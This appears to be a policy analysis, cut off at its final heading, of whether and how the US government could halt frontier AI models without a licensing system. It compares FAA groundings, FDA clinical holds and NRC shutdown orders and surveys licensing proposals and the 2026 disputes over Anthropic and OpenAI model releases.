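# Halting frontier AI when there is no license to suspend

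## Halt powers, licenses and how AI models reach users

A halt power is legal authority to stop an activity or product, temporarily or permanently. American regulators have many such powers. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft type, the Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. In 2026, officials, companies and members of Congress began to seriously debate whether the federal government has, or should have, a similar power over frontier AI models.

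A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this level rises as the technology improves. It considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders. Other developers of frontier models on its list are Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

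### The argument in three steps

The argument that AI differs from aircraft, drug trials and reactors runs as follows:

1. Established halt powers suspend a permission that the government has already granted.
2. A developer in the United States needs no such permission to build or release a frontier model.
3. A government that wants to stop a model must therefore find another legal basis in existing law, or create one.

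The claim about established halt powers generalizes from a few heavily licensed industries and has exceptions. For instance, American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the government can still order them to recall dangerous ones.

The claim about AI is largely accurate as a description of federal statutes. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give agencies.

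State law does not fill the gap. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared nine state, international and industry frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that they share the duties of writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing and reducing risks. Illinois also requires a third-party evaluation. California and New York ask developers to disclose their precautions, but neither makes them wait for official approval before release. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledges remain voluntary.

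Practice no longer matches the statutes, though. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing and stresses that Congress never explicitly authorized it. A company that complies with such a request is in effect waiting for permission, but no statute sets out when officials may withhold it or what happens to a company that releases its model anyway.

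The argument leaves open whether the missing legal basis has to be a license. Officials might find that basis in a statute written for another purpose. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and it lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. Congress might also pass a licensing law, or create an emergency power without licensing.

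### Permissions, filings, orders and recalls

Five legal terms matter here, and everyday life has an example of each.

- **Prior authorization** is government permission that someone must hold before starting an activity. A homeowner who wants to build an extension needs a building permit before work begins.
- A **license** is a prior authorization that carries conditions and that the authority can suspend or revoke. A driver's license is the familiar case: the driver has to obey the traffic laws to keep it.
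- A **filing**, or registration, is a duty to notify or enroll with an authority. A baker who trades under a name other than her own registers that name with the local government. If the office can turn a filing down, and the activity cannot start without it, the filing works as a permission whatever its title.
- A **standalone order** is a command to stop, issued under a statute to someone who needed no permission to start. Nobody needs a license to stay at home, yet officials can order residents to leave before a hurricane.
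- A **recall** takes back or disables a product that users already have. A toaster company recalls a model that catches fire.

The word "recall" doesn't specify whose authority a product is withdrawn under. A company can recall its toasters by choice or because a regulator ordered it to. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a June statement in which Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not be cause for "recalling" a commercial model. The word is an awkward fit for models like this one, which ran on servers that customers reached over the internet, so they had no copy to send back.

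Federal administrative law uses broader categories. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, "license" includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any other form of permission. "Order" covers every final agency decision outside rulemaking, including licensing decisions. A decision to suspend a license is therefore an order under the Act, so the word "standalone" is needed to distinguish an order that involves no license.

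The practical difference is what the law forbids by default. Traffic law bans everyone from driving on public roads without a license, and each license exempts one person from that ban. When the state suspends a license, the ban applies to that driver again, and no official has to write a new prohibition. The law lets people live in their homes by default, so an evacuation order is the entire prohibition, and it binds only the people and places it names. If the order expires or a judge strikes it down, the residents can go home, whereas a driver whose license expires has to stay off the road.

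A licensing law for AI would make release unlawful for everyone and then allow it model by model. If Congress wrote that ban broadly enough, a regulator could suspend a license without listing every version of the model or every way of selling it. An official issuing a standalone halt order would have to define its target each time, but the power to issue one can take effect quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill of each kind before Congress in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost at once, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

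### From a training run to a user

The reach of an order or a license depends on where the model is and who controls it. A model begins as a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. CSIS describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons, and so determine how an input becomes an output.

At the start of training, the network's weights are close to random. Thousands of specialized chips in a data center run text through the network, which predicts the next fragment of each passage. The software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After weeks or months of this, the network can produce fluent text, write computer code and solve problems. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer uses example answers, human ratings and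 computer-graded tasks to train the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Training produces files that contain the model's weights. Anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did.

Most customers of the leading American companies use the models through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to a server and receives answers. Chat apps work in much the same way. The model's weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off one customer, one country or everybody by changing the servers' settings. It can also open access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

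Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. This changes the weights and creates a new version of the model, so a legal order has to specify whether it covers that version too. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the new weights normally stay on the provider's servers.

Developers also use their models internally, often before any customer does, to write software, run experiments and help build the next generation of models. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this use. The SAFE AI Act would, because it would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, as Hashim and colleagues report.

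Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download these open-weight models, run them on their own or rented machines, fine-tune them and pass them on. The developer can remove the files from its website but cannot turn off the copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once its weights are public. They rate controlled access for a limited set of users as technically ready today. They give their lowest rating, for technology that lacks even working prototypes, to models that resist fine-tuning or run only on particular hardware.

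### What "stopping a model" can mean

A developer can sell a model, use it in-house and keep training it at the same time, so a demand to "stop" it can mean at least five things.

| Meaning | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| No new customers | Sign-ups and any wider launch | Use by existing customers, internal use, training |
| No outside use | All customer access, through the API or an app | Internal use, training |
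| No internal use | The developer's own work with the model | Storage of the weights and, unless the order also covers it, customer access |
| No further training | Changes to the weights, including fine-tuning | Use of the model as it stands |
| Deletion | The stored weights, and all use that depends on them | Use of any copy that someone else holds |

These demands can't be ranked simply from mild to severe. An order against further training might not affect hundreds of millions of users, and an order against outside use could still let the developer build a stronger successor. The demands can also overlap. The June directive covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff as well as customers, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts.

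The right choice depends on the source of the danger. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between the capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference, and they note that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter less and governments have to control its use. Deleting a model's weights is hard to reverse, since a developer without a backup would have to train the model again. It would also destroy evidence investigators might need to find out what went wrong. For a temporary halt, it makes more sense to keep the weights under guard.

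Legislators have begun to distinguish degrees of stopping an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Throttling a system means slowing or limiting it, which is milder than anything in the table. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, had a full-shutdown provision that covered copies and modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

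### Four positions on what should follow

Supporters of licensing want Congress to require government review before a model is released, and Third Way's *Check before launch* would withhold from the public any model that fails. Supporters of emergency orders want Congress to authorize officials to order a shutdown, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, without requiring every developer to get a license first. Others hold that export-control law already lets the Commerce Department require a license for a model after its release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this use of the law as a shift from its past focus on technologies such as semiconductors. Opponents of any permission requirement, including the Cato Institute (2026) and the James Madison Institute, argue that officials could use control over release to punish companies or dictate what their models produce.

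## How groundings, clinical holds and reactor shutdowns use prior permission

Aircraft, drug trials and reactors all require prior permission, but stopping them doesn't always mean suspending it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the MD-11 freighter in 2025 without suspending any certificates, and a reactor's license can require its operator to shut down before any regulator acts. The argument that AI is different starts from the claim that regulators stop all three by suspending a permission they granted earlier, so it doesn't account for these cases.

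### The certificates behind a flight

An American airliner needs several permissions before it carries passengers. The manufacturer holds a type certificate, which approves the design. Each airplane has its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. The airline needs an operating certificate, and its pilots need pilot certificates. Federal law forbids flying an airplane in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate.

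Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44709*, the FAA can reinspect an aircraft at any time, then suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. Normally it must first tell the holder its reasons and listen to the reply. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and the order has no effect while the appeal is pending.

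In an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists. The Board has five days to decide that question and 60 days to decide the appeal itself. It doesn't have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, and its rules of practice put the burden of proof on the FAA.

A different provision, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 46105*, is much broader. Subsection (c) applies when the FAA Administrator "is of the opinion" that a safety emergency in air commerce requires immediate action. The Administrator can then issue orders with or without notice, and can disregard the procedural chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act. The FAA must begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately afterwards. The subsection doesn't mention certificates or require the order's recipient to hold one.

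Most of the FAA's emergency orders have concerned individuals' certificates. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that nearly 60 percent of those issued in fiscal years 1990 through 1997 revoked or suspended pilots' operating or medical certificates.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On May 25, 1979, an engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. All 271 people on board died. The FAA ordered inspections, which found cracks in the pylon mountings of other DC-10s. On June 6, the FAA Administrator suspended the DC-10's type certificate and, with it, the airworthiness certificate of every DC-10 registered in the United States. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* reports that this grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines for 37 days.

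Because the DC-10 needed a type certificate to fly, the FAA could suspend the certificate without proving that the aircraft was unsafe. It found reason to believe that the DC-10 "may not" meet the requirements for the certificate, partly because a new audit of the certification data suggested that the pylon fell short of the rule on fatigue strength. The suspension was to last until the Administrator found that the aircraft met the certification criteria, so McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, faced the same standard as when it first applied.

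Even so, the FAA did not rely on the suspension alone. The order cited the earlier versions of sections 44709 and 46105(c). On the same day, the FAA issued a separate regulation, SFAR 40, which banned all DC-10s from American airspace, including those registered abroad.

*Blow to DC10 hopes* (The Press, 1979) reported a July ruling that would have lifted the grounding within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed successfully. An FAA lawyer replied that the planes would stay grounded anyway under a separate order, apparently SFAR 40, which prohibited them from taking off or landing in the United States. That order would have applied even if the suspension had ended.

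Foreign airlines challenged the prohibition, SFAR 40, in court and won. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, countries must recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. Several European governments had suspended their DC-10 certificates after the American order and restored them later in June with a new inspection program, but the FAA still refused to let those aircraft in. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set SFAR 40 aside in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981) because the FAA had never questioned whether the foreign governments met the minimum standards.

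The government had also argued that the foreign certificates lost their basis when the American type certificate was suspended. Robb declined to rule on this because the record did not show that the foreign governments had relied on the American certificate, and the British authority had itself asked for additional evidence. The suspension therefore grounded American aircraft, whose certificate the FAA had issued, but the ban on foreign aircraft was unlawful because other governments had issued their certificates. The judgment came too late to have any practical effect, since the FAA had ended both measures on July 13, 1979, and replaced them with mandatory inspections.

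### The 737 MAX in 2019

Forty years later the FAA chose differently and issued an Emergency Order of Prohibition for the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the planes had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA issued the order on March 13, the day new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite tracking data pointed to similarities between the two flights.

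The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and anyone else from flying it in the United States. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could apply for special permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair.

The order named three legal bases:

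- section 46105(c), the emergency power;
- section 40113(a), a general authority to issue orders and regulations that carry out the FAA's safety duties;
- section 44701(a)(5), under which the agency sets minimum safety standards.

Section 44709 is not among them. The MAX's type certificate and the individual planes' airworthiness certificates remained valid. The FAA relied on "the possibility of a shared cause" for the crashes, which it still had to investigate, and made no finding that the design fell short of certification rules.

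The choice of legal instrument determined who could review the decision. Boeing could have appealed a suspension of its type certificate to the Safety Board, which makes its own findings of fact. Challengers to the 2019 order had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

Certificates still mattered to enforcement. A pilot who defied the order risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of a pilot certificate. An airline risked losing its operating certificate, without which it could not fly any aircraft. Few airlines would take that risk by defying an order, even one they thought unlawful.

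Prior permission also shaped how the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended. After Boeing redesigned the aircraft, the FAA approved the amended type design on November 17, 2020. The next day it lifted the prohibition in stages, according to its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). New aircraft could fly once they received airworthiness certificates based on the amended design. American aircraft already in service first needed modifications, and airlines had to complete new pilot training. For foreign aircraft, the FAA turned to Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the provision on which it had lost in court in 1981. It planned to restrict access to US airspace where a foreign authority did not require the new design or something equally safe.

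The FAA can also ground a fleet with an airworthiness directive, a binding rule about a defect in a particular aircraft type. In November 2025 the left engine and pylon of an MD-11 separated during takeoff, much as in Chicago in 1979. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) banned further flight by MD-11s until owners had inspected and repaired them by an approved method. It also covered the DC-10 and MD-10, whose pylons are similar in design. The agency counted 167 affected American aircraft. Because a directive is a rule, the FAA had to justify skipping public comment, which it did by citing the danger. The grounding was still hurting FedEx's results the following spring, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026) on the German aviation site aero.de.

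The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX is the best evidence in aviation against the premise that a halt depends on prior permission, because the FAA acted under a power that doesn't mention certificates. But every American airline, pilot and aircraft bound by the order already had a certificate, so the case can't show how well such an order would work in an industry without them.

### Drug trials and approved drugs

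A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To test one in people before approval, it needs an exemption, which it requests by filing an investigational new drug application. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The FDA can also allow the trial to begin earlier.

If the FDA does not respond within 30 days of receiving the application, the trial can begin. Because the FDA can block the trial during that period, the application is in practice a request for prior authorization, even though it looks like a filing.

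The FDA objects to a trial by imposing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. Because the FDA uses the same order before and after a trial starts, the distinction between refusing permission and withdrawing it matters less than it does for aircraft.

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* explains that when a proposed trial is put on hold, nobody may receive the drug in it. If the trial is already under way, the company cannot recruit new subjects and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. For a Phase 1 trial, the first and usually smallest stage of testing in people, the grounds for a hold include an "unreasonable and significant" risk of illness or injury and investigators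 who lack the right training. The FDA's guidance on misconduct also describes holding a single study or study site, rather than a whole drug program, on credible evidence that an investigator has committed serious violations.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone and has to explain it in writing within 30 days. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, it is supposed to try to settle the problem with the company before imposing the hold. The trial can't resume until the company has answered the FDA's objections and the FDA agrees. The agency has 30 days to respond to a complete answer. If the problem is serious enough, it can terminate the application. *Termination*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, then requires the company to end every trial under the application and recall unused supplies of the drug.

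The rules also separate advice from commands. Under the neighboring section on communications, what FDA staff tell a company about a trial is "solely advisory" unless the agency issues a hold. A company can ignore that advice without violating an order, though it may regret doing so later. OpenAI had no comparable rule to consult when the government asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

Once a drug is on the market, stopping it becomes harder. Section 355(e) of title 21 lets the government withdraw an approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, but the manufacturer first gets notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this decision, so FDA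 officials can't make it. Joseph Califano, whose department was then called Health, Education, and Welfare, used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to a dangerous buildup of lactic acid.

Suspending a drug's approval makes further shipments illegal but does not bring back the bottles already in pharmacies and homes. Congress has given the FDA power to order recalls of medical devices, biological products such as vaccines, and controlled substances, but no general power to order recalls of ordinary drugs. For those, the agency asks the manufacturer to act. Companies usually comply, and if one refuses, the agency can go to court for a seizure or an injunction. A regulator can therefore control permission to sell a product without having the authority to retrieve what has already been sold.

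### Reactors

The ban on unlicensed activity is broadest in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act makes it unlawful to build, own or operate a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can revoke a license over any condition that would have justified refusing to grant it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) main instrument is an order under section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The order must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify it, and the licensee can answer and demand a hearing. It takes effect immediately if the Commission finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. The licensee can then ask for the immediate effect to be set aside. To keep it in place, NRC staff need adequate evidence, not just suspicion or unfounded allegations,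 but they don't have to prove that an accident would otherwise happen.

The Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down on March 31, 1987, after it learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. No equipment had failed. The owner had to satisfy the Commission that it had changed how it managed the plant, and the reactors did not restart until 1989.

Section 2.202 also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issue orders to people who hold no license but fall under its jurisdiction, even though nuclear power is the most heavily licensed of the three industries.

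Much of the work of stopping reactors involves no order at all. Every operating license includes technical specifications, a detailed set of limits for that particular plant. They contain three kinds of shutdown condition:

- **Safety limits** protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, for example by capping pressure in the cooling system. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart without the Commission's authorization.
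- **Safety system settings** determine when automatic equipment steps in. The operator has to set them so that the equipment corrects a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.
- **Limiting conditions for operation** list the equipment that has to be working. When something on the list fails, the operator has to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors give an operator two hours to restore an emergency diesel generator if both are out of service. If the operator can't, it has six more hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. It then has to cool the plant down in stages. The deadlines allow for the risks of an abrupt stop, much as the order grounding the 737 MAX let airborne planes land.

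The operator's duty to shut down arises without anyone at the NRC having to notice the broken generators, weigh the evidence or draft an order, and ignoring that duty violates the license. This is the strongest evidence in the three sectors for the value of a license, because the regulator and the company settle the stopping point before anything has gone wrong, while there is time to argue about it. Congress or an agency could also put shutdown conditions into a general rule, but a license makes it easier to fit them to one plant and its equipment.

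### What the license holder gets in return

A license also protects the company that holds it. Under Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license. It must also first give the holder an opportunity to show or achieve compliance, so a company that fixes the problem in time can keep its license.

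The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Regulators most want to act fast in these situations, and the sector laws have similar exceptions. The NRC's test for immediate orders uses nearly the same words. The FAA's emergency power goes further, because section 46105(c) sets aside the whole subchapter containing section 558.

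Section 558(c) also keeps a license for a continuing activity in force past its expiration date if the holder applied for renewal in time. The law bans running a reactor without a license, but the Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City kept running for years after its original 40-year license was due to expire in September 2013, while the NRC considered its renewal.

A company without a license, such as a frontier AI developer today, can't invoke the protections of section 558(c). It still has the more basic protection of section 558(b), which bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order unless a statute authorizes it.

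### How far the premise holds

The table sets the main instruments side by side.

| Sector | Permission | Halt instrument | Who must prove what | Route back to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Type, airworthiness or operating certificate | Suspension under section 44709 | The FAA must show that safety and the public interest require it | The holder shows that it meets the certification standard, or wins its appeal |
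| Aviation | The same certificates, which stay in force | Emergency order under section 46105(c) | The Administrator must form the opinion that an emergency requires immediate action | The FAA rescinds the order; for the MAX, after a new design approval |
| Drug trials | Investigational application in effect | Clinical hold | The FDA must identify a ground, such as unreasonable and significant risk | The company answers the objections and the FDA lifts the hold |
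| Marketed drugs | Drug approval | Immediate suspension under section 355(e) | The Secretary must find an imminent hazard | The manufacturer prevails at an expedited hearing |
| Reactors | Operating license | Order under section 2.202 | The NRC's staff need adequate evidence for immediate effect | The licensee corrects the problem and the NRC lifts the order |
| Reactors | Operating license | Shutdown condition in the technical specifications | The operator must monitor its own compliance | The operator restores the condition; after a breached safety limit, the NRC must authorize restart |

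A legal power to halt an activity doesn't have to depend on a license. Congress gave the FAA a power to stop flights without suspending any permission, and the agency used it for one of its most consequential groundings. A statute could give an official the same kind of power over AI models without first creating a license.

Prior permission helps explain what makes these halts work. A company first applying for permission has to show that its product is safe enough. If the regulator later wants to stop the product, the burden shifts to the regulator, but it can be light. A finding that the DC-10 "may not comply" was enough in 1979, and a possible shared cause of two crashes was enough to ground the 737 MAX in 2019. After the halt, the burden largely returns to the company. The FAA could keep the MAX grounded for 20 months because Boeing had to go through an established process for deciding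 whether its redesign was acceptable. The FAA could also audit the certification files and threaten action against airlines' certificates.

An emergency order for AI would come without any of this unless Congress provided it separately. An official could order a model offline because of a suspected danger, but there would be no agreed standard for the developer to meet to get it back online, or for the official to cite when refusing.

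## The case that a halt power needs a license behind it

Supporters of licensing think that a power to halt AI models would work badly without a licensing system behind it, and the dispute that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows why. The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks said the jailbreak was enough to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had surfaced only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models. No published standard determined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a halt, or which side had to prove its account.

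Rozenshtein, a law professor, left open whether the United States should license frontier models. But he concluded that if Washington is going to switch them on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a process. Supporters of licensing say that a license would provide both. In its strongest form, their case credits a license with six functions:

1. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't release the model until it meets a standard.
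2. It gives the regulator a file of test results and security plans before anything goes wrong.
3. It names a holder who answers for the model.
4. It attaches standing conditions, such as keeping a particular safeguard switched on.
5. It permits graded sanctions, from a tighter condition to a short suspension to revocation.
6. It defines how operation resumes, because the holder already knows what standard it has to meet.

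If Anthropic had held a license with a condition about jailbreaks, officials could have tested the reported flaw against that condition, restricted the model's cybersecurity functions during repairs, and lifted the restriction once the repair passed the same test. Both sides would have known which test results mattered, though they might still have disagreed about those results.

### The burden of proof

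Suppose the evidence indicates that a new model has a 5% chance of causing severe harm. If the law lets an agency stop the model only by showing that severe harm is more likely than not, the model stays available. If the law instead requires the developer to show that the chance is below 1% before release, the model stays off the market. The two laws would give opposite results for any estimate between 1% and 50%.

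But the example changes both who has to prove something and how much they have to prove. Congress could let an agency halt a model by showing that the chance of severe harm is above 1%. An agency that showed a 5% chance could then halt the model without a license to suspend. As in the 737 MAX grounding, a low threshold can achieve much of what supporters of licensing credit to the burden of proof.

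When the evidence is too thin to estimate the risk, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If nobody has tested whether a model can help design a pathogen, a law that relies on orders leaves the model on sale, because the agency can't show that the risk is above 1%. A licensing law keeps it off the market, because the developer can't show that the risk is below 1%.

A developer also knows far more about its model than the government does. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, gives this gap as one reason for requiring approval. If the agency bears the burden of proof, it has to build its case largely from the developer's records, which will contain less evidence if the developer avoids looking for dangers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the developer responsible for presenting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence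 that a system is safe enough for a given use.

The example omits the losses from wrongful halts. If twenty models each had a 5% chance of causing severe harm, the 1% rule would block all twenty, even though on average nineteen would cause none.

A halt that would prevent the harm entirely is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is the cost of the harm and *C* is the cost of the halt. If *p* is 5% and the harm would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so a $1 billion halt is worthwhile. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, and the same halt costs more than it saves.

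The break-even probability is *C*/*H*, the cost of the halt divided by the cost of the harm. A 1% threshold makes sense if the harm would cost 100 times as much as the halt, and a 50% threshold if it would cost only twice as much. This is why supporters of licensing concentrate on catastrophes. The state bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe using a figure of more than $1 billion in damage, alongside thresholds for deaths. For harm of exactly $1 billion and no deaths, a 1% threshold makes sense only if the halt costs less than $10 million.

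Other facts could change the answer. If a competitor already offers the same capability, taking one model offline may prevent little. A condition on release, such as limiting access to vetted customers, might cut the risk from 5% to below 1%. The 5% estimate could also be badly wrong. Salvador lists designing reliable experiments among the major challenges for an approval system. If no test can distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, no developer can meet the standard, and requiring a license has the same effect as banning release.

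### Licensing proposals since 2023

In the Senate on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). His proposal therefore included a halt power as well as a check at the start.

That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They observed that penalties come after a violation, while a license can prevent one. A developer would need a license to deploy a frontier model widely and would have to comply with safety standards to keep that license.

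They also considered requiring a license for development, because thieves could steal a model before its release and developers often use models internally first. They noted that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for testing. But they thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

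In their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Blumenthal's office released in September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

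In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs and aircraft more closely in *An FDA for AI?* They used the term "approval regulation" for licensing that depends at least partly on experiments with the product, and warned that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly. Regulators would have trouble defining the product, many different actors take part in building and using a model, and nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to some harms. This last problem undermines any rule that relies on a figure like 5%. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could help with some of these difficulties.

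Salvador based his design on aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run that would use more computation than a set threshold would first need authorization. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that particular model, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the model passed those experiments after training, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of use. The regulator and the developer would have to agree on what counts as safe enough before either knew the final results.

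In his May 2025 Senate testimony, Altman urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked for American innovation. Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

Researchers continued to argue for requiring approval. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, called approval regulation a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI. In their version, companies "must demonstrate safety" before regulators let them market a product. They also acknowledged that agency procedure might be too slow for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval before starting a run.

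In 2026 the Trump administration considered the idea. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which future models with major security implications would be released "after they've been proven safe". That standard would put the burden of proof on the developer, but the order President Trump signed in June created only a voluntary framework.

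Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants models to pass an evaluation before they reach the public. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also calls for a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. ARI doesn't call this licensing and uses that word only for the government's improvised restrictions in June, which it describes as a de facto licensing scheme.

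Two days before the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something weaker than a license. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" (quoted in Just Security) and for the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model found to present unacceptable risks (quoted by Rozenshtein). Under this wording, the government can block a model only after someone finds it dangerous, whereas a license applicant has to show that its model is safe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

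OpenAI has moved further from Altman's original proposal. Its 2026 blueprint would make developers submit models before release for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would therefore need an evaluation but not approval, whereas the FDA can refuse a proposed drug trial.

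### Which functions need a license

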